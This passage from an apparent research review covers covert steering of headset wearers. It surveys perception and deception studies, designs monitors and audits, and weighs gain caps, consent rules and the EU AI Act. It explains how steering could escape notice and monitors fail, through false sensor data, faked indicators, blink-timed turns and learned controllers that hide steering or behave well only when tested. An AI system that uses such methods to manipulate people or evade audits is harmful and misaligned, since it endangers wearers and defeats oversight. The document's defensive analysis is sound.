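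Participants also chose between pairs of identical products. The headset made the more expensive one look attractive and the cheaper one unattractive, for instance by adding a famous logo to one T-shirt and an imitation of a different brand's logo to the other. Wang and colleagues judged that the added images had influenced 22 or 23 of the 26 people in each of three such choices. Of the 22 people influenced in the T-shirt choice, 19 preferred the famous logo. Several people knew the images were virtual and still used them to decide, including one who said even a fake pattern gave "a psychological boost".

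This is the most direct evidence that a headset can shift a decision, but the measurement has problems. Wang and colleagues counted people as influenced if either their choice or their explanation depended on the images, so the count includes some who did not choose the promoted product. No group saw the products unaltered. Wang and colleagues assume that such a group would have split about evenly, but most people would presumably take the cheaper of two identical shirts. If so, the images had a larger effect than that comparison suggests. The purchases were also hypothetical, and people may care less about a fake logo when spending their own money.

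*Inception Attacks* (2024), a study from the University of Chicago, tested whether people would reveal personal information. Its 27 participants tried applications on a headset and rated them in an online form. Halfway through, the experimenters secretly replaced the headset's home screen and browser with copies that recorded what people entered. All 27 typed their university ID number into the copied browser without hesitating.

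The participants had little reason to hesitate, because researchers at their own institution, who were paying them, had already asked for the same number in a genuine form during the first half of the session. The result shows that they accepted the copy as the real browser, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would have entered a bank password and no evidence about movement.

### Noticing something odd and suspecting a person

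In the March 2024 version of the paper, 10 of the 27 Chicago participants (37 percent) recalled something unusual, such as a missing confirmation message or a shorter pointer beam, but only after the researchers had explained the deception and asked them about it. Before the explanation, only one person, who used virtual reality every day, had voiced any suspicion. News reports simplified these results. Evans (2024), in *Researchers Discover Vulnerability in Virtual Reality Systems*, wrote that 37 percent noticed a visual glitch when the attack began and that one person suspected malicious activity.

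People questioned after the explanation may recall something they really noticed, or they may reinterpret an ordinary moment as a clue. Suma's questionnaire guarded against this reinterpretation by mixing invented changes with the real one, but the Chicago interview had no such check. The number of people who noticed something at the time is therefore uncertain.

Nine of the ten thought the oddities were system glitches and had not worried about them. Of the 20 people whose interviews Cheng and colleagues could analyse, 14 at first took the false signals for glitches, and some thought the virtual content was there to help them. In Wang's study, people picked up what looked like a real building block and set off a video advertisement. Their first explanations included a bug, a part of the experiment and an application funded by advertising, but nobody's was that someone meant to deceive them.

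To suspect steering, a person who notices an error must think it serves someone's purpose, and to resist, they must also work out what it is making them do. Some of Casey's players felt the effect of the drift when they had to reach further than usual, but did not infer that they were crossing the room. A glitch is a reasonable explanation because headsets do lose track of their position and redraw scenes wrongly. If a steering program's errors resemble these glitches, wearers may notice them often and never suspect the program.

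People are probably less suspicious in a laboratory than elsewhere, because they expect strange things to happen in a study and trust the researchers not to harm them. One of the Chicago experts said that they would probably have looked into the oddities if it had not been a user study. Ten of Cheng's participants guessed that the false signals might be deliberate, but they attributed them to the experiment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their cover story may also have encouraged innocent explanations. The low rates of suspicion are therefore weak evidence about people at home, who would have no experimenter to trust. But people at home would also have nobody to tell them afterwards that an apparent glitch was deliberate.

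Suspicion did not reliably protect people either. Two of Cheng's participants worked out the full purpose of the study, and the false signals still affected them. High ratings for an experience also do not show that the display left a person's behaviour unchanged. Wang's participants rated the navigation and shopping applications, which had altered their routes and choices, at about 80 out of 100 for usability, compared with about 70 for the two applications whose deceptions disrupted the task. The disruptive deceptions worked at least about as often as the smooth ones, which does not support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the most effective deceptions feel the best. All 26 participants touched a false building block, 22 of them because they thought it was real, and 22 gave up on a tidying task because virtual flowers disguised the bin they needed.

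### Whether a warning helps

The natural way to measure the effect of a warning is to use the same manipulation on two groups and warn only one. None of the five studies did this, but there is some indirect evidence.

In the card-counting task, Cheng and colleagues told only the last 16 participants to stay aware of their real surroundings. Six of them responded to the message before the cards had gone, compared with two of the first five, who did not get this instruction. The groups are far too small to rule out a benefit, but the results do not suggest a large one. One participant said she couldn't both count the cards and stay aware of her surroundings, so she chose to count the cards.

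In *SwitchAR*, Wombacher, Li and Gugenheimer (2025) told participants more explicitly that they had been manipulated. The headset first showed the real room through its cameras, then switched to a three-dimensional reconstruction of the room, which a program could alter. None of the 20 participants noticed the switch, and only one noticed the alteration that followed. The researchers then revealed that a manipulation had taken place and repeated the procedure. Participants still could not detect the switch, because it was too slight to see even with a general warning.

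Experience may help more when people can see the change and only need to interpret it. One of Wang's participants said that after seeing through one disguised object, they knew how to work out the others. Cheng's participants also learned from earlier false signals, but what they learned could mislead them. One noticed that the virtual box appeared together with the real green one, so he decided to click whenever a virtual box appeared. He then clicked on the next box, which was red. A program that varied its methods could exploit such habits, although Cheng's experiment showed the signals in a fixed order.

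### Replications and reports from outside the laboratory

No one appears to have published a replication of the Human Joystick experiment. The studies by Jiang and by Wang support its general finding, since they also led people who had not been warned to walk somewhere they would not otherwise have gone. But Jiang's participants walked only a few metres toward a target, Wang's walked around objects in plain sight, and neither study repeated the slow drift of a whole scene during a game. It remains unknown how fast the scene could move before most players noticed. It is also unknown whether players would keep missing the movement over weeks of use at home, because Casey's sessions recorded at most 15 minutes and Wang's participants spent about 25 minutes on their tasks.

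There is even less evidence from ordinary use. Evans reported in April 2024 that no user had yet described an attack like the Chicago one. Cheng and colleagues mention injuries and deaths among people using applications such as Pokémon Go, a phone game that places virtual creatures in real locations, but nobody designed the game to hurt them. Those accidents show that virtual content can lead people into physical danger, but they aren't evidence of covert steering, because the players could see what they were following.

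The lack of complaints is only mildly reassuring. Thirteen of Casey's players learned they had crossed the room when they hit a wall, and the others when the experimenters told them or when they took off the headset. A person at home who ended up a metre or two from where they expected would probably blame the tracking or their own sense of direction, and would have no reason to report an attack.

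## Detecting steering from tracking and display data

A headset holds better evidence of unnoticed steering than its wearer, who has little except memory to rely on afterwards. The headset's sensors measure where the head went, and its software determines where the virtual camera went. A gain monitor is software that compares the two movements and reports any difference. Engineers have tested many of the parts such a monitor would need, but nobody appears to have published a test of a complete one against covert steering.

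### How a gain monitor would work

The monitor would repeat four steps:

1. Record the position and direction of the wearer's head, using tracking that the application cannot alter.
2. Record the position and direction of the virtual camera at the same moments.
3. After a set time (the window), subtract the head's turn from the camera's turn, and divide the distance the camera covered by the distance the head covered.
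4. Report a departure from one-to-one mapping if the difference in turn is further from 0, or the ratio of distances further from 1, than measurement error can explain.

Subtracting the displayed turn from the real turn works better than dividing one by the other. When someone walks a curve but sees a straight path, the displayed turn is zero, so dividing it by the real turn gives zero however sharp the curve is. Subtraction also cancels ordinary glances to the side, which appear equally in the tracking and display data.

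When someone walks at 1 metre per second along Steinicke's threshold curve, which has a radius of 22 metres, the system adds about 2.6 degrees of false rotation to the view each second. The walker may not notice because they have no separate record of which way they are facing, but an instrument can easily measure the rotation.

### Tracking error and the length of the window

How quickly the monitor can raise an alarm depends on how accurate the tracking is. In *Robot-Driven Calibration and Accuracy Assessment of Meta Quest 3 Inside-Out Tracking*, Lopez-Xarbau, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues (2026) fixed a headset to a robot arm and compared its readings with the arm's movements. For turns to the left and right, the typical error was 0.26 degrees and the largest was 0.58. This is a best case, because the arm turned at no more than 11 degrees per second in a well-lit room and the researchers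 averaged three runs. *Head-Mounted Display for Clinical Evaluation of Neck Movement* reports similar errors of 0.32 to 0.67 degrees for people moving their necks while wearing a Quest 2.

Suppose the monitor compares the displayed camera's rotation with an accurate outside measurement of the head's rotation, and the headset's own tracking can be off by up to e degrees at any moment. A turn is the difference between two readings, so its error can reach 2e degrees. The alarm threshold must be at least that high to avoid false alarms on an unaltered display. Tracking error can also hide up to 2e degrees of the rotation an altered display adds, so the added rotation must reach at least 4e degrees to guarantee an alarm. If the display adds ω degrees per second, the measurement window must last at least 4e/ω seconds.

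| Largest tracking error | Window for steering at the threshold (2.6 degrees per second) | Window for a tenth of that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 degrees (slow robot arm) | 0.9 seconds | 8.9 seconds |
| 2 degrees (assumed for natural walking) | 3.1 seconds | 31 seconds |

The alarm would come when the walker was about 2 centimetres off their line with the smaller error, and about 20 centimetres off with the larger one. Very gentle steering is harder to catch in time. In the worst case in the table, someone with enough room would have walked 31 metres and drifted more than 2 metres sideways before the alarm came.

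Timing errors can matter more than tracking errors. Banaszczyk, Łysakowski and colleagues (2024), in *How Accurate is the Positioning in VR?*, found that a headset's records and those of an outside camera system could be up to 200 milliseconds apart. If someone turns their head at 100 degrees per second, that gap, if uncorrected, adds 20 degrees of false rotation. The error disappears once the head is still, so anyone checking for steering could align the two clocks or compare directions only when the head is hardly turning.

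A monitor inside the headset could avoid most of the tracking error by using the same readings as the application. If the tracker is wrong by a degree, an unaltered virtual camera is wrong by the same amount, and the difference between them is still zero. The monitor could therefore use a very short measurement window. But it would miss any steering that came from false tracking data, because the camera would follow those data.

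### Slow drift looks like slow steering

Position is harder to check than direction over long periods. *XR Reality Check* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared five devices. A person wore one device and carried two others on dummy heads stacked above it, while twenty-eight cameras recorded the devices' actual paths. Over a whole path, the average position error was 3.6 centimetres for the Apple Vision Pro, 4.5 for the Quest 3 and 9.1 for the HoloLens 2. Bare walls gave the devices less to track. In one fast movement, the error of the XReal glasses doubled from 9 to 18 centimetres when the experimenters removed the pattern from the walls.

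These errors would matter little for a strong translation gain. At a gain of 1.26, two metres of real walking produce 52 centimetres of extra displayed movement. The errors matter more for the slow slide that carried Casey's players across a room. In that case the scene moved at 1 centimetre per second whether or not the player moved. To detect the slide, the monitor has to compare positions rather than ratios, because a player standing still covers no distance to divide by. If position readings can be off by 5 centimetres, the same formula gives a window of 20 seconds, during which the scene moves 20 centimetres. The players were being moved to a spot 1.9 metres away, so the monitor would detect the slide well before they reached it. With errors of 18 centimetres, detection would take 72 seconds, and a slower slide could be mistaken for ordinary tracking drift.

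### Honest applications that break the mapping

Many applications depart from one-to-one mapping between physical and virtual movement for good reasons. Redirected walking keeps people away from walls, joysticks move the viewpoint while the body stands still, and a virtual car carries a seated driver down a road. A monitor that treated all of these as steering would set off alarms so often that people would learn to ignore them.

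Applications could declare such movements in advance. For a car, the monitor could then compare the wearer's head movement with the virtual cabin instead of the road. But a developer who wanted to hide steering could declare that an ordinary room is the cabin of a slowly turning ship, so a declaration helps only if the wearer can see it or someone checks it.

When covert steering is rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains covert steering, and a monitor catches 99 percent of those sessions but also raises an alarm in 1 percent of the others. In 100,000 sessions it would raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be correct. These rates are invented, but they show why an alarm should prompt a closer look at the records rather than an accusation.

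Measuring a gain also doesn't reveal its purpose, because the same curve can take someone away from a wall or toward a place that an advertiser chose. Steering by layout, as in Suma's virtual office, involves no gain to measure.

### Finding the displayed motion

The headset platform doesn't automatically receive the virtual camera's position, even when an ordinary graphics program draws the scene. Under OpenXR, an application submits each image with the head pose it drew the image for, but it need not report where it placed the camera in the virtual world. It can therefore submit a correct head pose with a redirected view. To detect this, the platform's owner could require applications to report the camera's position and check a sample of those reports against the images.

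A world model may have no camera position to report. Xie and colleagues' video model receives the wearer's head pose, but the movement it generates may not match that pose exactly. The monitor would have to estimate the displayed movement by tracking how features in the scene shift from one image to the next.

Researchers already use such estimates to test video models. *WorldCrafter* (2026) compares ten model versions using 725 generated videos. A program recovered the camera's path from each video, and the researchers measured how far that path departed from the one they had requested. The average rotation error ranged from 13.5 for the best version to 54.1 for the worst, though the comparison gives no unit. None of the models had been told to steer, so this fourfold spread suggests that a poor model could easily set off an alarm. Some of the error may also come from the program that recovered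 the paths.

*SierpinskiCam* (2026) reports a test of three such programs on videos with known camera paths. Their average rotation errors were almost the same, at 0.62 to 0.64, but here too the printed comparison lacks a unit. An error of 0.6 degrees would be about as good as the headset tracking in the robot test, while an error of 0.6 radians, or 34 degrees, would be useless to a monitor.

Whatever program estimates the path, distance is hard to recover from a single view, because a short step through a small room produces the same images as a long step through a large one. To handle this, *Momentum* (2026) divides each estimated path by its own greatest distance from the start, in blocks of 32 images. *WorldCrafter*'s comparison also rescales each path before scoring it. Rescaling is reasonable for testing whether a video has the right shape of movement, but it removes any constant gain,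 so a model that always displayed 1.26 metres for each metre requested could still get a perfect distance score. A headset's separate images for the two eyes might supply the missing scale if the model kept the distance between the two viewpoints correct.

A monitor cannot safely discard doubtful readings, because some may be evidence of steering. *GameVerse* (2026), which describes a collection of gameplay videos, lists three common faults in estimated camera paths: sudden jumps, rapid jitter and slow drift. It scores each clip for these faults and removes the unreliable ones. In a live monitor, the same filter could remove a turn hidden in a blink, which looks like a sudden jump, or gentle redirection, which looks like slow drift.

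### Whether the body gives steering away

If the displayed motion is unavailable, the wearer's reactions might reveal that it has been altered. *Sensitivity to Redirected Walking Considering Gaze, Posture, and Luminance* (March 2025) was the first study to link the strength of redirection directly to both eye movements and posture. Eleven people with an average age of 23 wore a Quest Pro in a virtual office and turned on the spot until the displayed view had turned about 90 degrees. The rotation gain took nine values from 0.6 to 1.4. Each person made 108 turns in bright virtual light and 108 in dim light, at least 12 hours apart, and said after each turn whether the virtual movement had been smaller or greater than the real one. Lighting did not significantly affect their detection thresholds.

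The researchers measured sway as the headset's average horizontal distance from its central position. They also measured how fast the eyes moved between jumps, and counted jumps and blinks.

| Measure | Change when the gain rises by 1 | Change when it rises from 1 to 1.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Sway | 5.1 centimetres more | 1.2 centimetres more |
| Eye speed between jumps | 0.90 degrees per second faster | 0.22 degrees per second faster |

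The right-hand column applies the paper's slopes to Steinicke's upper threshold for rotation. For eye jumps, the paper's summary reports an increase of 5.8 per turn for each rise of 1 in gain, but its results report a decrease of 5.8. In the results, the effect of gain also depended on how long the turn lasted, rising by 0.9 jumps for each extra second. Combined with the decrease of 5.8, this means that a higher gain reduced eye jumps in turns shorter than about 6.4 seconds and increased them in longer ones.

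These average effects are too small to reveal steering in one person from a few turns. The paper's standard error for sway, 0.47 centimetres from 2,376 turns, implies that sway could vary by as much as 6 centimetres from turn to turn for other reasons. With that much variation, a program would need about 250 turns by the same person to distinguish a gain of 1.24 from normal with a 5 percent chance of error either way. If the variation were only 2 centimetres, it would need about 30 turns. Both figures assume that the program already has a measure of the person's normal sway and that the turns are independent. A gain monitor with access to the camera would find a mismatch of 17 degrees in a single 90-degree turn.

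Sway and eye speed rose steadily with the gain, so a gain of 0.8 would make someone look slightly steadier than they would with no steering (a gain of 1), and a program that searched for unsteady people would miss it. Because the virtual turn was always about 90 degrees, the gain also changed how far people really turned, from 150 degrees at a gain of 0.6 to 64 degrees at 1.4. Some of the effect may therefore come from making a shorter turn rather than from the mismatch between real and virtual turning. The experiment did not test walking, so it is unknown whether steering people along a curved path leaves similar traces.

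Eye trackers add their own noise. *Eye Tracking Signal Quality Evaluation* (2026) tested three headsets with 30 people each. On the Quest Pro, the average error was about 1 degree for a typical person, but developers would have to allow for 6.7 degrees to cover nearly all users. An error affects the measured eye speed only if it changes between readings. At the Quest Pro's rate of about 72 readings per second, a false shift of 0.1 degrees from one reading to the next looks like a movement of 7 degrees per second, more than 30 times the effect of the gain in the table.

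Gaze data can help a program estimate whether people notice an alteration. Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.43 between gaze behaviour and how often people noticed that their arm movements had been altered. Their classifier sorted cases into more and less noticeable with 92 percent accuracy, but it assumes that the movement has been altered, so it does not detect steering. They used their model to keep redirection unnoticed, strengthening the redirection while a virtual boxer was attacking and weakening it when the player was more likely to notice. Eight people tried the technique in two applications and reported less physical effort and a stronger feeling that the virtual body was theirs.

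### When the sensors themselves are wrong

A gain monitor compares tracking readings with the displayed camera, so it depends on accurate tracking. Jiang and colleagues used physical signals to disturb a headset's sensors, which altered what people saw without changing the headset's software. The application responded normally to the false readings, so a gain monitor would have found a one-to-one mapping even as people walked past the edge of the safe area.

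One defence used a small vibrating motor attached to a headset. The motor vibrated more strongly when the motion sensor reported faster head movement along one axis, where there is normally little movement. During an attack, false readings made the motor vibrate strongly while the wearer's head was barely moving, and the wearer could feel the mismatch.

Five volunteers who had never worn a headset tested the vibration defence. The researchers scored it 1 if the wearer reported nothing abnormal, 3 if they reported something within a minute, and 4 if they did so within 10 seconds. The average rose from 1.8 without vibration to 3.2 with it, while ratings of immersion fell slightly, from 2.8 to 2.6 out of 4. This is promising for such a cheap part, but five people are too few to estimate how often the defence would work, and they knew to look for an attack. The motor also wouldn't vibrate if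 an application bent someone's path while the sensors worked properly.

Jiang and colleagues suggest a second defence, which they have not built. A program could learn how the motion sensor's readings normally relate to the movement in the headset's camera images, and raise an alarm when they disagree. This check would give a gain monitor a more trustworthy record of the head's movement. Independent developers could not easily add it, because most headset makers restrict access to the raw sensor data, according to Hu and colleagues.

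### What wearers, platforms and auditors could check

No single party has all the evidence. The table compares what each could find out, based mainly on how the systems work rather than on tests.

| Kind of steering | Wearer | Company running the headset platform | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered path or turn | Often misses it | Can calculate it if the camera's position is available | Can compare outside tracking with a recording of the display |
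| False sensor data | May notice drift, but not its cause | Misses it unless another sensor disagrees | Can measure it with outside cameras |
| Rearranged scene | Sees the result, but may miss the change | Could log each change | Can compare repeated runs |
| Hidden goal | Cannot see what else the system could have shown | Knows the goal only if it has access to the system's settings | Needs those settings or many comparisons |

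Wearers are poor witnesses even after someone has told them about an attack, as the participants in *Inception Attacks* showed. A log would be more reliable. Storing the position and direction of the head and the virtual camera 90 times a second would take only about 18 megabytes an hour. For a generated scene, the log would also need either the images themselves or the model's version, inputs and random settings, so that someone could recreate the images. It would also have to record changes to the layout and the system's goal, which the head and camera data don't include.

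The application should not keep this log itself, because a harmful application could falsify it. *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* (2022) describes an attacker who tricks someone into installing such an application, which then reads the same tracking data as any other. The platform could keep an independent log, but the paper also assumes that the attacker may have compromised the whole system, and the platform's owner could be the one doing the steering. In either case, only a check from outside the platform would help.

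A live indicator could reveal steering to the wearer, perhaps with an arrow pointing to a fixed wall of the real room or a reading of how far the real path has bent in the past minute. No study described here tested such an indicator. An attacker might disable or fake one, since Casey's team switched off the grid that warns players about walls and the Chicago researchers replaced the headset's home screen with a copy. Applications must therefore be unable to do either, which favours a separate light or vibration over a symbol in the scene.

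### Running the same session again

An auditor could test whether a system's goal affects what it displays by repeating a session with the same movements and changing only the goal. The equipment for repeating the movements exists. Banaszczyk and colleagues recorded people's head movements while they played games sitting down, then had a robot arm repeat them with a headset on a dummy head. The arm can return to a position to within 0.03 millimetres. They also streamed the headset's display to another device, where an auditor could record the images. They were comparing the tracking of two headsets, so using the arm to look for steering is still a proposal.

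Unlike a person, the robot does not correct its path, so any false rotation that a program added would stay in the recorded images instead of bending the walk. But its arm reaches only 85 centimetres, so it cannot repeat a walk across a room. To test longer walks, the auditor could feed recorded tracking data into the software, if the company allowed it, or ask people to walk with a second device as a reference. Hu and colleagues tested the Vision Pro as a reference device. Its estimates of other devices' errors explained 83 percent of the variation in the true errors over short stretches, but only 39 percent over a whole path. It could therefore help to detect a sharp curve more reliably than a slow slide.

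Generated scenes differ from run to run even when nothing has changed, so the auditor would first have to measure that ordinary variation. Suppose a street musician appears near a sponsor's building in 50 percent of runs under a neutral goal. If a commercial goal raised this to 80 percent, about 40 runs under each goal would usually reveal the difference. If the increase were only to 60 percent, the auditor would need almost 400 under each. This method could detect steering by layout, which a gain monitor cannot, but the auditor has to know which differences to count. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work on detecting manipulation with models that interpret both images and text. Such a model might help compare thousands of scenes, but it would find nothing suspicious about a well-placed musician in a single run.

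*WorldExam* (2026), a set of tests for world models, offers a simpler check that needs no access to the goal. It pairs each movement with its reverse, such as a right turn and then a left turn, and tests whether the model returns to the original view. An auditor could use this to find a door that had moved or turns that the program exaggerated in only one direction. The check would not detect a gain of 1.2 in both directions, because the two errors cancel.

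A replay also leaves out the wearer's reactions. A program that waits for a blink before steering, or stops when the wearer hesitates, would get neither signal from a dummy head. It might not steer the dummy head but still steer a person, so auditors would also need some sessions with people who do not know what the test is for.

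## Limits on steering and the law on manipulation

A monitor can report steering only after it has begun, but headset makers and lawmakers can act in advance by limiting how far an application may alter the displayed motion and for what purpose. Nobody appears to have tested such limits against a program that tries to steer people covertly, so the arguments for and against them are based mainly on the perception experiments and on how headsets work.

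### How designers imagined people getting hurt

For *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality*, Tseng and colleagues held two online workshops, each with four researchers and designers. Participants imagined a time 10 to 20 years ahead when headsets track the whole body, people wear them outdoors, and programs can alter any movement without the wearer noticing. They then invented ways to injure wearers by altering their movements while the wearers still felt in control of their actions.

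Participants came up with 19 scenarios. In seven of them, the program steers the wearer's walk or arm, which Tseng and colleagues call puppetry. For example, a virtual maze leads the wearer to a real staircase, or the wearer reaches for a virtual apple, picks up something hard and bites it. Other scenarios rely on a mismatch between the scene and the room. The program shows a chair where there is none, hides an open window, or draws an enemy over a passer-by so that the wearer punches them. Falls and punches were the most common causes of injury. Participants also considered whether victims would blame themselves, because people who blame themselves may fall for the same trick again.

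These ideas came from eight people, none recruited for expertise in security, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot show how likely such attacks are. To show that the attacks are feasible, the researchers built two applications from published techniques. In one, a single real step stands in for three virtual ones, and the program redirects the player to it each time they climb to pick apples. Sometimes it switches the redirection off, so the player steps up where there is no real step. In the other, the player tries on virtual caps, and the program shifts the displayed controller just before it reaches the head, so the real one hits the headset. The researchers did not test either application on people because of the danger.

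Tseng and colleagues propose several safeguards. Applications should disclose that they alter movement and why, seek informed consent where the risk is high, and let people choose how much alteration to accept and stop it at any time. App stores should check for these techniques and give applications a standard rating. Headset platforms could supply a library of approved redirection methods and restrict access to the cameras. The researchers would like the law eventually to recognise a "right to perceptual integrity".

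### A cap on gains

A platform could block any gain above a fixed limit. This would stop a program from rotating the scene sharply enough to make someone stumble, and it would reduce how far the program could bend a person's path over a given distance. But it would block only the steering that people are most likely to notice.

Rothacher's average threshold of 6 degrees per metre illustrates the problem. Its confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 degrees per metre between people. If individual thresholds follow a bell curve, different caps would have roughly the following effects.

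| Cap (degrees per metre) | People whose threshold is above the cap | Sideways shift after 5 metres at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (a tenth of the average) | Nearly all | 0.13 metres |
| 2.6 (Steinicke's threshold) | 96% | 0.57 metres |
| 6.0 (Rothacher's average) | 50% | 1.3 metres |
| 7.6 (the conventional limit) | 20% | 1.6 metres |
| 9.2 | 5% | 1.9 metres |

If the cap were set at the average detection threshold, half of all wearers would detect the strongest permitted steering on fewer than half of their walks, even when they were looking for it. A program designed to stay hidden could also steer less than the cap allows. At 3 degrees per metre, it would still move someone about 65 centimetres sideways over 5 metres.

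A cap of 0.6 degrees per metre would make covert steering fairly harmless in a living room, but it would make redirected walking useless, because a full circle would need a clear space about 190 metres across. Even the cap at 6 degrees per metre would restrict legitimate users, because Rietzler's participants accepted much stronger gains.

Tseng and colleagues suggest keeping alterations above the perception threshold so that wearers are aware of them, which is nearly the opposite of a cap. Based on the figures in the table, a minimum of 9.2 degrees per metre would exceed the threshold of 95 percent of people. However, someone absorbed in a game might still miss the bend, and someone who felt it would not know its purpose. The developer would have to disclose that purpose to make the steering visible in any useful sense. A cap limits how much damage the steering can do if the disclosure is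 false or nobody reads it.

The apple-picking game also shows that a cap should cover more than the strength of redirection. The player stumbles because the redirection stops, when the mapping between real and virtual movement may be exactly one-to-one. A platform could require programs to change gains gradually, including when switching them off, but the player could still end up short of the step.

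It is unclear whether any headset maker's developer rules, or any safety standard, now set a numerical limit on gains. Tseng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that platforms lacked simple protections against their two applications, but store rules may have changed since. The 7.5-metre radius is a convention among researchers, not a safety standard.

### A cap on total displacement or exposure

Small gains do harm when they add up, so a platform could limit the total shift instead. It would track how far the wearer is from where a one-to-one mapping would have put them, and stop the program when that distance reaches a fixed limit. With a limit of 50 centimetres, the slow slide in Casey's experiment would have ended after 50 seconds, about a quarter of the way to the chosen spot.

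The platform would have to limit how far a program can move the wearer sideways, as well as the difference between the real and displayed heading. Suppose it limited only the heading difference, to 30 degrees. A program using the conventional 7.5-metre radius would reach that limit after 3.9 metres of walking, with the wearer 1 metre off a straight line. A program using Steinicke's gentler 22-metre radius would reach it after 11.5 metres, with the wearer 2.9 metres off. A program could also bend the path 30 degrees to the left and then 30 degrees back, which would restore the heading but leave the wearer well to one side.

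A 30-degree limit would greatly disrupt ordinary redirected walking. Under the conventional radius, it would interrupt someone walking a steady curve about every 4 metres, whereas Chang's simulated walkers needed a reset only every 25 metres in a large empty room. Games could avoid some of these interruptions by alternating between steering left and right.

A limit on exposure would be less restrictive. The platform could limit how long a program may keep bending the path in the same direction, since walkers in Bölling's study adapted under that condition. Most controllers already steer both ways, so few legitimate applications would reach the limit. It should also reduce aftereffects.

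Neither limit depends on where the wearer is standing, even though a 20-centimetre shift that is trivial in the middle of a carpet is dangerous at the top of a staircase.

### One-to-one mapping unless the wearer agrees

A platform could require permission for altered motion, as it might for the camera or microphone, and keep the mapping between real and virtual movement one-to-one until the wearer grants it. Applications that never need redirection could then never use it, which would protect people from a great many programs. Games that do need it would only have to show one extra request. Flying, driving and joystick movement would need exceptions, and each exception could be used to hide steering.

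The platform would also need a way to enforce the default. Under OpenXR an application places its own virtual camera, so it can ignore the default. Tseng's library of approved techniques would help if applications had to request redirection from it and could not use their own techniques. Developers of new techniques would then have to wait for approval.

Even strict enforcement would not stop steering by layout, as in Suma's virtual office, or by false sensor readings.

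### Boundaries and a view of the real room

Many headsets let people mark out a safe area, and show a grid or the camera's view of the room when someone approaches the edge. This protects against the most obvious injuries, whether from mistakes or attacks, but it interrupts the game, and does so more often in small rooms.

A boundary doesn't prevent a system from steering the wearer inside the marked area, or toward a hazard that has appeared since the wearer drew the boundary, such as a dog or an open cupboard door. It is also little use to someone walking through a city in a headset, a scenario Tseng's participants imagined.

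The boundary has to be beyond the application's control, unlike the grid that Casey's team switched off. Even then, false sensor readings could lead people past it, as in Jiang's walking test. A camera view helps only if it is real, and Wombacher's participants could not tell a real view from a reconstruction. The headset would therefore need a direct route from the cameras to the display, ideally with a physical button. Wearers can also lift the headset to get a view that no program can change, and an application could ask them to do so before they walk near stairs.

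### Keeping the goal away from the viewpoint

All the limits so far restrict what the program does to the view. A platform could instead restrict the information given to the program that sets the view. One program would pursue the application's goal, such as telling a story or selling clothes. Another, supplied by the platform, would set the virtual camera only to keep the wearer clear of obstacles, and would receive no information about purchases, session length or the wearer's interests.

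Separating the steering program from the sales program looks practical because a steering program like Chang's needs little more than the shape of the room and the wearer's location. A developer who rewarded the sales program for purchases could not then train it to bend anyone's path, because it would have no access to the steering gains.

The separation would rule out some good uses. A training application may need to guide a person's hand to a real tool, and a film director may want to turn the viewer toward the action. In both cases, the program that has the goal must influence the viewpoint.

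The separation would also be incomplete. Some of the best controllers, such as the one by Williams and colleagues, need to know where the virtual walls are. A sales program that draws those walls could arrange them so that a controller with no sales purpose steers the wearer where the seller wants. It could also steer the wearer by placing a street musician or a locked door in the scene, without adjusting the camera. If the headset's maker runs both programs, wearers must trust its claim that they are separate unless someone outside the company checks.

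### What a wearer has agreed to

People who agree to redirected walking have usually heard only one reason for it: the room is small, so a program must bend their path to keep them off the walls. Their agreement doesn't plausibly extend to bending the path so that they pass an advertiser's stand, because they never had the chance to weigh that purpose. The gains may be identical in both cases, so a consent request that describes only the technique omits the purpose, which people would most want to know. Tseng and colleagues add that even wearers who consent may not know what their movements will lead to, since they cannot perceive the alteration.

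The case for asking permission is stronger for gains, which alter the wearer's motion, than for persuasive scenery, although the scenery may well influence more purchases. A developer might reply that supermarkets also lead customers past goods they did not come for, without asking permission. The comparison is fair for a virtual street with a layout that favours a sponsor, because the wearer can see the street and turn round. It is much weaker for gains, because a shopper who walks straight ahead really does go straight ahead, while a headset wearer has no means of checking.

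A sensible rule would tie consent to the purpose of the steering, so that developers would have to ask users again if the purpose changes. Learning systems complicate this because a developer may not know in advance what tactics the system will find. But the developer does know what the system is rewarded for, and could tell users, "This program adjusts your view to keep you playing longer." Most people could understand that, and some would refuse consent.

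Constant notices are unlikely to work. A controller may alter the view at almost every step, so a warning light would be on nearly all the time and would soon stop being informative. Busy people also miss messages, as Cheng's card-counting participants did. No experiment described here measured how people respond to a notice they see every day.

Resets might be a better moment to show this information because the wearer has already stopped. The headset could briefly show the real room, which way they are facing and how far the program has turned them since the last reset. A map of their real path at the end of the session would distract them even less. It would come too late to prevent an accident, but it would let people notice a pattern of steering that they could not feel.

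### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act directly covers some of this steering. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use certain hidden or manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in a harmful way. Recital 29, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the ban, names virtual reality as something that could make such manipulation easier because it gives more control over what people see and hear. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not ban anything by itself.

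The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, set out four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. The guidelines do not bind courts.

The ban covers AI systems that are on the market or in use, and it applies both to the company that supplies a system and to an organisation that uses it professionally. A hand-written rule such as steer-to-centre might not count as an AI system, but a controller trained like Chang's almost certainly would. Research before a product goes on sale is exempt, so the ban does not stop laboratories from running deception studies. A company that trained its controller on paying customers could not rely on that exemption.

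**A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.** The Act does not define these terms. The European Commission describes subliminal techniques as influencing people without their being aware of the influence, how it works or its effects. Stimuli too subtle to notice are included. Rotation below the detection threshold fits that description well. The Commission also lists misdirection, which means drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. The distractors in Zou's experiment did much the same.

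The Commission states that the ban can cover a system that learns manipulative techniques from its data or by exploiting its reward, even if the developer did not intend this. A controller that learned to hide its steering because suspicious customers left early could therefore fall within the ban. So could a system that learns to recognise tests and behaves well only during them, which is one of the Commission's examples. The Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the supplier has taken suitable precautions.

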